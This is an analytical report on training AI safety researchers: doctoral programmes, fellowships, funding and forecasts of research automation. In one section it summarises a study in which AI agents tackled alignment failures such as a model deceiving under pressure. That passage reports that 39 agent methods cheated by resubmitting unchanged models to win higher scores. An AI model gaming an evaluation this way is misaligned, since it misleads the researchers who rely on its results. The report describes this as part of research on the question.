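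If Huang and colleagues are right, the gap may be widening even though no course has got worse, because the number of people who can build models is growing faster than the number who can check them. According to Stanford HAI, the number of people completing American master's degrees in AI software and related subjects rose by 82 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

Safety engineers, by contrast, often lack training in machine learning, because few needed it while their industries' standards discouraged using machine learning. An engineer who trained on brakes and relays can work out how a stuck valve might lead to an explosion, but may not know how to tell whether a car's training data includes enough examples of snow. They can learn this later through professional courses if their employers give them time.

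Safety organisations already have plenty of applicants, so people find the field without having studied it. Gaps in degrees better explain why so few of those applicants are ready for the work. The gaps would matter little if a machine-learning graduate could learn safety engineering in a few months on the job, but Khlaaf's complaint about badly borrowed techniques suggests it is harder than that.

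### Research money and computing power

Professors hire researchers and buy equipment with grants, so more people work on subjects that attract grants. The largest recent source of public grants for alignment in the UK is AISI's Alignment Project. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had over £27 million and was backing about 60 projects in eight countries. It also offers researchers computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists.

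If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million equally, each would get £450,000. At £100,000 a year for a researcher, including the university's overheads, that pays one person for four and a half years. That helps a professor with a good idea and an experienced postdoc to work on it, but it would not pay for a new permanent professor, so it does little about the shortage of supervisors.

Private AI investment and the Alignment Project's £27 million are poor proxies for capability and safety funding. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in the latest AI Index, as Quartz reported, which is about 8,000 times the project's money at $1.30 to the pound. The larger figure covers every kind of AI company, and much of it has nothing to do with capability research. The £27 million leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what other funders give. A fair comparison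 would divide one company's research budget between safety and capability.

Many experiments on large models need thousands of hours on expensive processors. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that it would donate $250 million of computing power over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the $50 million donated each year would keep about 2,300 processors running continuously. Most of the donation will go to the wider UK research community, and a share will go to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

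The $250 million value is NVIDIA's own estimate, and the company benefits when researchers learn to work on its chips. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reported for Imperial's student newspaper that the college had not yet named the projects or departments that would benefit. A university cannot count on the donation for a doctoral programme until it knows how many hours of computing time its students will get and for how many years. It would also still need to fund stipends and provide supervisors.

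More computing power also won't give students access to the most advanced models. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations University, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as dataset size for several of their largest systems. A student who wants to know when in training a model learned to flatter its users needs copies of the model from different stages of its training, which only the developer has. She could study a smaller model that anyone can download, but she would have to show that her findings apply to the larger one.

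Capability researchers at universities also lack computing power. A professor who wants to build a better language model needs even more processors than one who wants to test it. This shortage therefore explains why people leave universities for companies better than it explains why they choose capability over safety. Some safety research needs hardly any computing. A student writing a safety case for software that sorts hospital patients by urgency mainly needs the hospital's cooperation.

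Grants are a stronger explanation. Companies fund capability research because they expect to earn money from it, while independent safety research depends heavily on governments and charities, and partly on the companies it might criticise. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its money. AISI runs the fund with a mostly academic advisory board, which should limit OpenAI's influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) points to a wider concern that a few companies help to decide what AI researchers study because they control data, computing power and skilled staff.

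A lack of supervisors, as well as a lack of money, holds safety research back. Where an organisation can afford more staff but has nobody to supervise them, the most useful grant would pay a senior researcher to move into the field.

### Recognition

Academics build careers on publications and citations, so students may avoid safety research if they expect it to bring them fewer of either. The evidence for this is thin. AI papers funded by large technology companies tend to be cited more, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. But this could be because those companies fund stronger researchers or more fashionable topics, and some of the papers they fund are about safety.

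Safety papers have become more common at the main research venues, which is evidence against the idea that safety research is harder to publish. A student who studies how to stop chatbots giving dangerous answers can publish in the same places as one who makes chatbots better at mathematics. Students whose work includes safety engineering are more likely to have trouble publishing. A careful hazard analysis of one hospital's software may prevent deaths and still seem too ordinary for a machine-learning conference, because it contains no new method.

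Attitudes within universities may matter too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Everyone interviewed at the frontier companies had thought seriously about this possibility, but academics had often given it little thought. The academics described a sceptical culture that grew out of decades of broken promises about AI. A student who wants to work on this risk might well have a supervisor who considers it unrealistic.

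This covers one risk among many, and the interviews were not a representative survey. Scepticism can also help safety research, because a professor who enjoys finding flaws in other people's claims is well suited to testing a company's assurance that its model is harmless.

People also blame the lack of a recognised profession. A surgeon or an airline pilot needs a licence, which keeps unqualified people out and shows employers who is qualified. Nobody needs a licence to test an AI model, so employers have to judge applicants for themselves. Licensing requirements might also show a mid-career engineer what to study before applying.

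The lack of a licence cannot explain why fewer people enter safety than capability research, because neither field requires one. Requiring a licence could even reduce the number of safety workers for a few years, since people would have to agree on what to examine and existing staff would have to find time to pass. The case for licensing is stronger for auditors, whose reports strangers have to trust, than for researchers.

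### What employers choose to fund

The main objection to all these explanations is that safety and capability researchers have much the same skills. Both train models, design experiments and write code. If so, employers already have the people they need but assign most of them to capability work.

An AI company with 1,000 researchers and engineers, 50 of them on safety, could double its safety staff within weeks by reassigning another 50. A doctoral centre with ten graduates a year would need five cohorts to supply that many, and the first would take four years to graduate.

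When a company builds a better model, it attracts customers and keeps the revenue. When its safety team stops a model from helping criminals break into a hospital's computers, much of the benefit goes to the hospital. So a company will tend to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, even if its managers care about it. This incentive directly shifts the balance toward capability research. Universities can't change it, but laws that require safety work, or make companies pay for the harm they cause, might.

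One way to test the objection is to see what happens when new funding appears. The UK government announced the Alignment Project in summer 2025 and was funding 60 projects by the following February. That is too little time to train a researcher, so the grant holders were already trained, and the money gave them a reason to apply. This supports the objection only if some of them were new to the field. If most had worked on alignment for years, the fund mainly kept them there. AISI could find out by checking the grant holders' earlier publications.

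Some safety posts stay empty for months, though employers could fill them from thousands of capability researchers if the two fields required the same skills. Employers may be too choosy, but someone who is good at making models faster may not be able to work out how a model might deceive its testers.

The overlap between capability and safety skills also depends on the job. An engineer who has trained language models for years can probably build a filter for dangerous requests. But the same engineer could not move straight to a medical device company and show that an insulin pump with a learned component was safe, because that takes knowledge of hazards, patients and regulators that capability research does not teach. Reassigned programmers would be even less help to philosophers and lawyers.

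The objection is largely right about technical jobs at frontier AI companies. It is much weaker for regulators, makers of cars and medical devices, and universities that need supervisors, because these employers have few or no capability researchers to move into safety work.

### What a doctoral programme can change

A doctoral programme can fill the gaps in its students' education without waiting for every undergraduate degree to improve. It can teach hazard analysis to a computer scientist and machine learning to a safety engineer. It has more control over these gaps than over the other reasons fewer people enter safety research.

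A doctoral programme in AI safety can ease the shortage of supervisors, but mostly in the long run, because its graduates will not supervise their own students until the mid-2030s. In the meantime, it can bring new people into the field within a year by pairing established professors from different departments. This works only if the university counts joint supervision as part of the professors' workload, because a professor who does it as a favour will stop when she gets busy.

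A programme with enough students can also negotiate for things that one student would struggle to get, such as a share of NVIDIA's processors or an agreement with a developer to study an unreleased model. It can tell its examiners to value a thorough safety case as highly as a new algorithm, although conferences may still reject the resulting paper.

A doctoral programme in AI safety has no influence over what companies pay, how many safety posts they open or whether a regulator can afford to hire its graduates. If these factors keep people out of safety, many graduates will instead take capability jobs, for which their training will have made them good candidates.

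## When a doctorate is the right route

A doctoral student spends about four years preparing for work that other people enter after a 12-week fellowship or a master's degree, or directly through interviews. In the extra years, the student can learn to choose research problems and supervise others, and employers say they lack people who can do this. But a doctorate is a poor use of time if AI systems can do the same research before the student finishes.

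### The routes compared

According to MATS (2026), the next round of its fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London, with mentors from AI companies and research charities. Technical applicants don't need machine learning experience. The doctorate in the table is the University of York's PhD in Safe AI. The terms shown come from *SAINTS CDT*, the university's guide for people applying in 2025. The other rows give typical arrangements.

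| Route | Length | Who pays | Entry level | What people usually do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (York) | Four years full-time or eight part-time | The centre pays the fees and a stipend of at least £19,237 a year | A first-class degree, or an upper second and a master's; relevant work can count instead | Academic research, safety or product work in industry, regulation |
| Fellowship (MATS) | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | MATS pays $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and computing | Strong reasoning and signs of research ability | Research at a safety organisation or AI company |
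| Master's degree | One year full-time in the UK, often two in the United States | Usually the student or an employer | Usually a bachelor's degree | An engineering job or a doctorate |
| Short course | Usually days or weeks | Usually the employer | A job in engineering, management or regulation | The same job, with new skills |
| Direct hiring | No training first | The employer pays a salary | Proof of skill, such as working code or published research | The job itself, sometimes with promotion to research lead |

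A doctorate costs more than a fellowship in total but much less per month. York's stipend comes to about £77,000 over four years. Fees of about £5,000 a year would bring the total to £97,000, or $126,000 at $1.30 to the pound, before the cost of supervision, computing and shared training. When raising money for 2026, MATS estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800, or about $14,000 a month. At those prices, a funder could support three fellows for the cost of one doctoral student. The difference may be smaller now, because a technical fellow's stipend and full computing budget alone could reach $67,200 in 2027.

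After the 12-week fellowship, fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months with funding. About 80 per cent of those who applied in recent rounds succeeded, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

The University of York does not accept people who want to study for the doctorate part-time while keeping a full-time job. A 40-year-old rail engineer would have to give up her salary for £19,237 a year. The university also runs short courses for people like her, and has trained staff at the National Health Service, the Health and Safety Executive and the Department for Transport. Engineers learn to argue, with evidence, that an AI system has a particular property, and regulators learn to review proposals to introduce AI. A short course won't teach her to invent a new way of testing neural networks, but she may never need to do that in her job.

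A master's degree suits someone who needs to learn a whole new subject, such as a mechanical engineer who has never trained a model. 80,000 Hours warns that most master's degrees in machine learning prepare students for industry, so anyone aiming for a doctorate should look for a research-focused one.

Some people need no further training. 80,000 Hours mentions two rough tests from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These tests are several years old, and AI agents can now write much of the code, so passing one is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be.

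### Where the alumni go

MATS reports that 75 per cent of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but does not explain on its website how it counted them. Earlier in the year, MATS (2026) reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. The newer figure may be lower only because the newest alumni are still looking for work.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety. He called the result "directional" and told a reader that he had judged by eye who counted as working in the field. He found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. He estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

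MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the analysis, and its figures for the share working at safety organisations are inconsistent (50 to 80 per cent or more in the text, 83 to 100 per cent in the table). The answers about what had helped alumni are more useful. Thirty-two credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit seems to come from convincing employers of abilities the alumni may already have had.

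Selection makes all these results hard to interpret. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. Those who received offers might well have found safety work without MATS, and nobody has measured how many would have.

Past results may not hold for new fellows either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80 per cent of the lower number stayed, the field would gain 1,600 workers in a year, but the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only 1,100 in total. Some people complete two fellowships, and the count of 1,100 is probably low. Even so, employers would have to hire far faster than they ever have, and many of this year's fellows will probably work elsewhere.

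Anthropic says that more than 35 per cent of past fellows on its programme, which does not require a PhD, joined the company full-time to work on safety. This is a good result for the fellows, though a company that runs a fellowship partly to find staff will naturally hire many of them.

York's doctorate has no comparable record because its first students have not finished yet. York's page on short courses lists organisations that have sent staff but doesn't report what they did differently afterwards. A funder choosing between these routes today has alumni results only for the fellowships, and those results make the fellowships look good.

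### What employers look for

Employers told MATS that they trust a recommendation from a researcher they know over credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This favours fellowships, whose mentors often work in the field or have friends who do. A doctoral student can get an equally useful reference only if employers know her supervisor or the people at her placement.

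However, employers also said three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. A doctorate gives them several years of evidence. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda, and says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. That doesn't prove the PhD made them good at directing research, since people who enjoy it are more likely to start a PhD.

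According to BlueDot, employers want research leads who are recognised experts and have taken research from a question to publication. A good doctorate provides the publications, but employers also want experience of managing people and of working on a large shared codebase, which a doctorate seldom provides. A student who writes all her own code for four years may struggle in her first week on a system that 50 engineers maintain.

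Demand has been moving towards the skills a doctorate teaches. MATS's 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and found that the large AI companies badly wanted experienced researchers to work through their backlog of experiments. By the end of 2025 employers still wanted these researchers, but expected to value judgement more as AI took over routine work. This is partly because experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed a program badly, whereas juniors often accept the program and somebody has to rewrite it later.

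In policy work, employers value time inside government more than academic study. Candidates often don't know which agency regulates what, or how a bill gets from draft to vote. MATS's interviewees thought people learn this best by working in a congressional office or an agency. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. A doctorate in AI safety would meet none of these requirements unless it was in law or policy.

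### The objection from time

A student who starts a four-year doctorate in September 2027 will finish in 2031. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist. It defines this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, before the student would finish her first year. The group's timelines had become "slightly shorter" again by August, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

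Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 from AI experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

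These forecasts could both be right, because they concern different events. A company might stop needing human programmers in 2028 even if no AI system matches the best lawyers, doctors and safety engineers until 2047. The student needs to know how long her own kind of work will require people, which neither forecast covers directly.

Recent experiments suggest which research is most exposed to automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, such as a model lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model out of the behaviour, trained it for about 30 minutes, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and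 try again for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one problem. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for the human participants, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

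The contest was uneven because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, while the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. Two of them have ties to Anthropic, which makes the agents. But the price difference is real. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding processors. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

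Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without, and the human ideas made no clear difference. This result is awkward for doctoral training, which is supposed to teach people to choose a promising direction. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed people, this time at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

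The agents could try hundreds of ideas because somebody had already built tests that showed within an hour or so whether each one had worked. No such test exists for whether a hospital's safety case has missed a hazard, or for a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet. The paper originally appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the finding better. Trying 20 training methods against a public benchmark now looks like a bad plan for a 2027 thesis, and it looks much safer to study how to tell whether the benchmark measures anything that matters.

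Defenders of the doctorate reply that students do research while they train. 80,000 Hours argues that people spend the first couple of years of any career learning, so a student with a good supervisor and topic may achieve as much as she would in a job. She can also leave if AI progresses faster than she expected. This is a good reply, but 80,000 Hours wrote it when it thought AI might transform society by the end of the 2030s. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast would expect less time to recover from a slow start.

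Another reply is that somebody must be able to check the agents' work. Of 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. AI systems caught these attempts, so the cases don't prove that checking needs a person. But people decided what counted as cheating and chose the tests. A regulator deciding whether to accept an agent's evidence about an insulin pump will need staff who can find flaws in that evidence themselves. Universities will also need supervisors with doctorates for as long as they train anyone in the subject.

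### How long a doctorate takes to pay off

Nobody has measured how much a doctorate increases a safety researcher's output, but a calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a graduate could produce one unit of useful work a year in a research job now. If she did a doctorate instead, she would produce half a unit a year for four years and 1.5 units a year after that.

By the end of the doctorate, the student would have produced two units of work, and a colleague who took the job would have produced four. She would then produce half a unit more than him each year, so she would need another four years to catch up. The doctorate leads to more useful work overall only if her work stays useful for more than eight years from the day she starts. For a student who begins in September 2027, that means beyond September 2035.

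In general, if the doctorate lasts *d* years, the student produces *s* units a year and the graduate produces *g*, the doctorate breaks even after *d*(*g* − *s*)/(*g* − 1) years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Years to break even | Date, for a start in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | September 2035 |
| The student produces 0.8 units a year | 5.6 | Spring 2033 |
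| The student produces 0.2 units a year | 10.4 | Early 2038 |
| The graduate produces 2 units a year | 6 | September 2033 |
| The graduate produces 1.25 units a year | 12 | September 2039 |
| The doctorate takes six years | 12 | September 2039 |
| Without the doctorate, she would spend a year looking for a job | 6 | September 2033 |
| Work loses 10 per cent of its value with each year of delay | About 11 | Autumn 2038 |
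| Work loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay | Never | Never |

The graduate's later output is the hardest number to guess and one of the most important. If she is no more productive than her colleague, she never catches up. He will probably improve with experience too. If he reaches 1.25 units a year by the time she graduates, her advantage is only a quarter of a unit and she needs 12 years instead of eight. But a graduate who supervises three juniors may add far more than half a unit through their work, and many organisations are short of supervisors.

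The year of job-hunting is a realistic assumption, given how many people apply for junior posts. The comparison is very different for someone who would otherwise never work in safety. If she would instead be improving a shop's product recommendations, everything useful she does in the doctorate is a gain for safety.

She also doesn't know how long her work will stay useful. Suppose there are only two possibilities: AI systems replace her in 2031, just as she finishes, or in 2047. In the first case she loses two units of work by doing the doctorate. In the second she gains eight units over the 16 years after she graduates, so she ends up six ahead. If the two dates are equally likely, she should expect to be two units ahead. The doctorate is the better choice unless she thinks the chance of the early date is above 75 per cent.

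This reasoning treats a year's work in 2028 as equal to a year's work in 2045. Many people who expect AI to take over research soon think the work done just before then matters most, because it affects how safe those systems will be. For them, the last two rows of the table are more relevant. If safety work loses a fifth of its value with every year of delay, no length of career makes up for four slow years at the start.

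### Which roles need a doctorate

York tells applicants that many AI careers do not require a PhD. The table shows whether the main kinds of safety work usually require one.

| Role | Is a doctorate needed? | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or doctoral supervisor | Yes, almost always | Very few |
| Research lead in technical safety | Usually | Promotion after several years of carrying out research |
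| Theoretical researcher | Yes in a university; often useful elsewhere | Strong mathematics and original ideas on open problems |
| Research engineer at an AI company | No | Direct hiring, a fellowship or a software job |
| Engineer who builds safety into AI products | No | Industrial experience, often at the same company |
| Safety engineer in cars, aviation or medicine | No, except to develop new methods of assurance | Work experience, short courses or a part-time master's degree |
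| Regulator or auditor | Only for a few specialists who judge unfamiliar evidence | Short courses for inspectors; experience in the industry |
| Policy adviser | Rarely | Work in government; a law or policy degree for some posts |
| Research manager or head of operations | No | Management experience and good knowledge of the field |

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, and points out that a great research manager does not have to be a great researcher. Someone who has run a hospital laboratory for ten years could learn the field and start helping a team of scientists in less time than a doctorate takes.

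The choice is hardest for people who want to lead research but have never done any. They can try a fellowship before committing to a four-year doctorate. The next MATS round ends on 10 April, and York's 2025 deadline for first-stage applications was 19 May. If York keeps a similar timetable, a fellow could find out whether she likes research and still apply to start that September.

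## How existing doctoral programmes are built

A university offering a doctorate in AI safety has to choose which disciplines to admit, who picks the thesis topics, and whether students work in one building or in several countries. Existing programmes differ widely on these choices. Two of the older ones, a centre in London and a European network, have run long enough to show what can go wrong.

### York: many disciplines on one campus

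The University of York's doctoral centre, SAINTS (from "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems"), takes about 12 students each September and plans to train 60 over five years, starting with the 2024 group. The students come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, economics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology. All work mainly at the university's Institute for Safe Autonomy but can also use their own departments' facilities.

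Applicants for a British doctorate often find a supervisor and propose a topic before they apply, but applicants to the doctoral centre at the University of York do neither. They describe their qualifications, work experience and skills, and explain how their interests fit one of two research themes. One theme covers keeping a system safe as it and its surroundings change, and the other covers the safety of systems that act more and more independently of people. The university asks applicants not to contact the academics who run the centre, because those academics also select the students.

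Staff assess the first-stage applications without knowing whose they are, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. The best applicants then spend a day in York, where staff watch how they collaborate in round-table discussions and a panel interviews each of them. This format makes sense for a programme in which a philosopher will have to work with a robotics engineer. It may also favour people who talk confidently in front of strangers, and a candidate in Nairobi would have to take a long flight to compete for one of a dozen places.

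York sets no quotas for disciplines. The mix depends on how good the candidates are, so a year with outstanding computer scientists and weak law applicants could produce a group with no lawyers.

Students who can't program attend a boot camp just before the course starts. Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, with group and individual assessments, and then spend more of their time on research. They agree on a thesis topic with their supervisors after accepting a place, and finish with an 80,000-word thesis.

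York's application deadline moved from May in 2025 to 7 January for students starting in 2026, and the next competition opens in November or December 2026. If the deadline falls in early January again, someone joining the MATS fellowship later that month will have to apply to York before finding out whether she likes research, or wait until 2028 to start.

### King's and Imperial: one technical method

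King's College London and Imperial College London built their centre, Safe and Trusted AI, around a single family of techniques called symbolic AI. A symbolic program works with facts and rules that a person can read, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers. According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, the centre chose symbolic AI because researchers can verify explicit models and guarantee that solutions based on them are correct. For example, if a hospital's scheduling program contains the rule that no nurse works more than 12 hours, a researcher may be able to prove that the program never produces a rota that breaks it.

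Students learn these techniques and train in the ethics and philosophy of AI, responsible research, public engagement and entrepreneurship. They do a group project with industrial partners, take part in a hackathon and can apply for internships. Although students learn about ethics and law together, few of them will be philosophers or lawyers, because the centre normally expects a first-class degree in computer science or a related subject.

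UKRI paid for five yearly groups of students at the CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, starting in 2019. The second group had 11 students (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020) and the fifth had 20 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). King's also bid for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. UKRI shortlisted that bid and 31 others, including York's (UKRI, 2023), but the King's bid is not among the 12 that won funding.

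Since then the centre has offered "aligned" places, which give students the same training but depend on outside funding. It offered at least four for 2024, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now*, including one with funding from the telecoms company BT and a possible placement there. For 2025 the centre advertised a single place, on auditing AI assistants that generate articles.

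The centre is still training its current students. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *STAI CDT Sandpit* (2026) reports that it ran a three-day "sandpit", a workshop for developing research ideas, on AI safety in the communications sector in April 2026. The centre has welcomed self-funded students, but applicants who need funding to start in 2027 would need to ask whether it has any funded places.

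York could soon face the same problem. Its five funded intakes run from 2024 to 2028, so without new money it would admit nobody in 2029, although its last intake would be studying until 2032. A university that wants to hire permanent staff for a centre should first ask who will fund a sixth intake.

### European networks

The Safer Autonomous Systems (SAS) network divided its 15 three-year posts among seven organisations in five countries and had no central campus. Ten more organisations took part as partners. The organisations included universities such as KU Leuven in Belgium and companies such as Bosch, Airbus and Jaguar Land Rover.

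The organisers wrote the 15 projects in advance and designed some of them to fit together. Pissoort, who coordinated the network, describes one researcher who would generate virtual worlds for testing robots and another who would measure how many of the possible situations those worlds covered. Other projects dealt with self-driving cars, autonomous ships, clinical chatbots and radio interference. Fourteen of the 15 projects were technical. In the remaining one, Orion Dheu studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm and proposed a new legal framework.

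Three of the 15 posts changed hands before the network finished in April 2023, according to CORDIS's *Safer Autonomous Systems*, and the new researchers did not always continue the same work. The first holder of one post studied how to detect data unlike any used to train a neural network. Her successor assessed software design and testing on a robot in a small factory.

SHAPE-IT, a second EU network of 15 researchers, began in October 2019 and combined just two fields. It aimed to train people who could work with both vehicle engineers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes a driving-simulator study in which two of the researchers tested whether coloured lights at the edge of a driver's vision could show the car's estimate of how reliable its automation was. People from two fields can share an experiment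 like this more easily than people from eight, especially when they all study the same kind of machine.

SAS recruited for a fixed set of posts and then closed. Students in a network that recruits once all find out at the same time that, for example, a hospital takes five months to release its data, whereas at a centre with yearly intakes, second-year students can warn new ones.

### Additions to an ordinary doctorate

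A funder can also leave students in their own departments and pay for extras. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems interact, does this through its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. The fellowship does not cover tuition fees or living costs, which the foundation lists as a change for this round.

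Students at any accredited university can apply by 20 December 2026 with a two-page proposal. The topic must involve problems between AI systems, preferably ones with different goals, such as two shopping agents bargaining for rival buyers. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. The fellowship lasts a year, and fellows can extend it if they stay on the subject and the foundation has the money.

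At $2.50 per processor-hour, the $7,000 would keep one processor running for nearly four months, enough for small experiments. Four years of the fellowship would cost $30,400, about a quarter of the $126,000 needed for a York student's stipend and fees at 2025 rates. The foundation could therefore support four students for about what it would cost to fund one fully, but only if someone else already pays their living costs. It will mostly influence what existing doctoral students study, and do less to increase their number.

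A fellow may also be the only person in her department working on the subject. The foundation invites fellows to its events and introduces them to researchers, but it can't give them a supervisor who knows the field. Graduate schools such as relAI, which Munich's two large universities run jointly, reduce this isolation by adding shared courses to doctorates in separate departments. The US National Science Foundation has funded traineeships with a similar structure.

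| | SAINTS (York) | Safe and Trusted AI (King's and Imperial) | SAS (European network) | Cooperative AI fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Eight, including law, philosophy and sociology | Mostly computer science, with training in ethics and law | Engineering and computer science, with one legal project | Any, if the topic fits |
| Size | About 12 a year, 60 in all | 11 in the 2020 intake and 20 in 2023; a few places since | 15 posts | Individual awards |
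| Length | Four years | Four years | Three years of funding each | One year, renewable |
| Taught time | Much of the first six months, less afterwards | Spread alongside the research | Spread alongside the research | None |
| Placements | At companies and public bodies | Optional internships | Research with industrial partners | None |
| Who sets the project | Student and supervisors, after the offer | Supervisors list projects; applicants can propose their own | The network, before recruiting | Student and supervisor |
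| Main funder | UKRI | UKRI until the 2023 intake, then other sources | European Union | A charity, for research costs only |

Some UK centres teach for longer than York does. The UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, at Manchester and Cambridge, spends the first year teaching the fundamentals of machine learning and leaves three years for research. That year is a quarter of the degree, while York's first six months are at most an eighth. A full year works well if all the students need the same subject. York's groups mix lawyers with computer scientists, who would spend much of the year on material they already knew.

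### Who pays

UKRI divided £117 million among the 12 centres it chose in 2023, an average of £9.75 million each. The 16 centres in the first round shared £100 million, an average of £6.25 million each. A centre that received £9.75 million and trained 60 students would have £162,500 per student. Four years of stipends at the current minimum of £21,000 a year, plus fees of about £5,000 a year, would use £104,000 of this. The remaining £58,500 would have to cover staff, shared courses, travel and any rise in stipends.

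Companies and other partners promised the 12 centres a further £110 million, but UKRI counts cash together with contributions in kind, such as facilities and expertise. A lecture from a Google engineer may be valuable, but it can't fund a student's stipend. Anyone planning a centre should ask partners to list cash and in-kind contributions separately, and budget for stipends from the cash alone.

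Stipends have become less equal between domestic students and those from abroad. UKRI raised its minimum stipend by 8 per cent to £20,780 in October 2025, and the minimum for 2026–27 is £21,000. The government's *TechExpert* scheme, which includes York's centre, has since added up to £10,000 a year for 500 domestic doctoral students in technical subjects. For 2026 entry, the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* therefore offered £31,000 to students who qualify for UK fees and £21,000 to students from abroad.

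The extra money makes a doctorate more attractive to a British graduate who has a job offer from a software company. It also means she receives 48 per cent more than a classmate from India who takes the same courses. According to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025), written for applicants to a defence and security centre, the scheme exists to build the UK's own capability. The university concedes that this is hard on international students, who already face higher costs. Students on the higher rate have extra duties. At another participating programme, they spend ten days a year on the scheme's activities, which include promoting technology careers, according to Plant BioDesign's *TechExpert provides an additional stipend for 500 UK doctoral students* (2025).

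UK centres also limit how many foreign students they fund. King's set the limit at 30 per cent of a group, which would allow three people in a group of 12. A centre may therefore turn away strong candidates because of their nationality, though a government may reasonably want to train its own citizens first.

In its first AI strategy, published in 2026, UKRI commits £1.6 billion to AI over four years and promises more doctoral and fellowship places "co-designed with businesses". Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of the strategy's six priorities. When UKRI announced the strategy, it did not say how many doctoral places there would be or set any aside for safety.

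Businesses can tell a university which skills they can't find, but they are unlikely to suggest a thesis on how companies hide accidents. A university that applies for this money to train safety researchers should also invite a regulator or a patients' group to help design the programme.

### One discipline or several

The best argument for training computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists together is that each could miss what the others would find. If a hospital buys software that decides which patients doctors see first, a computer scientist can measure how often it is wrong, a lawyer can work out who is liable if a doctor follows its bad advice, and a sociologist might discover that nurses ignore it on busy nights.

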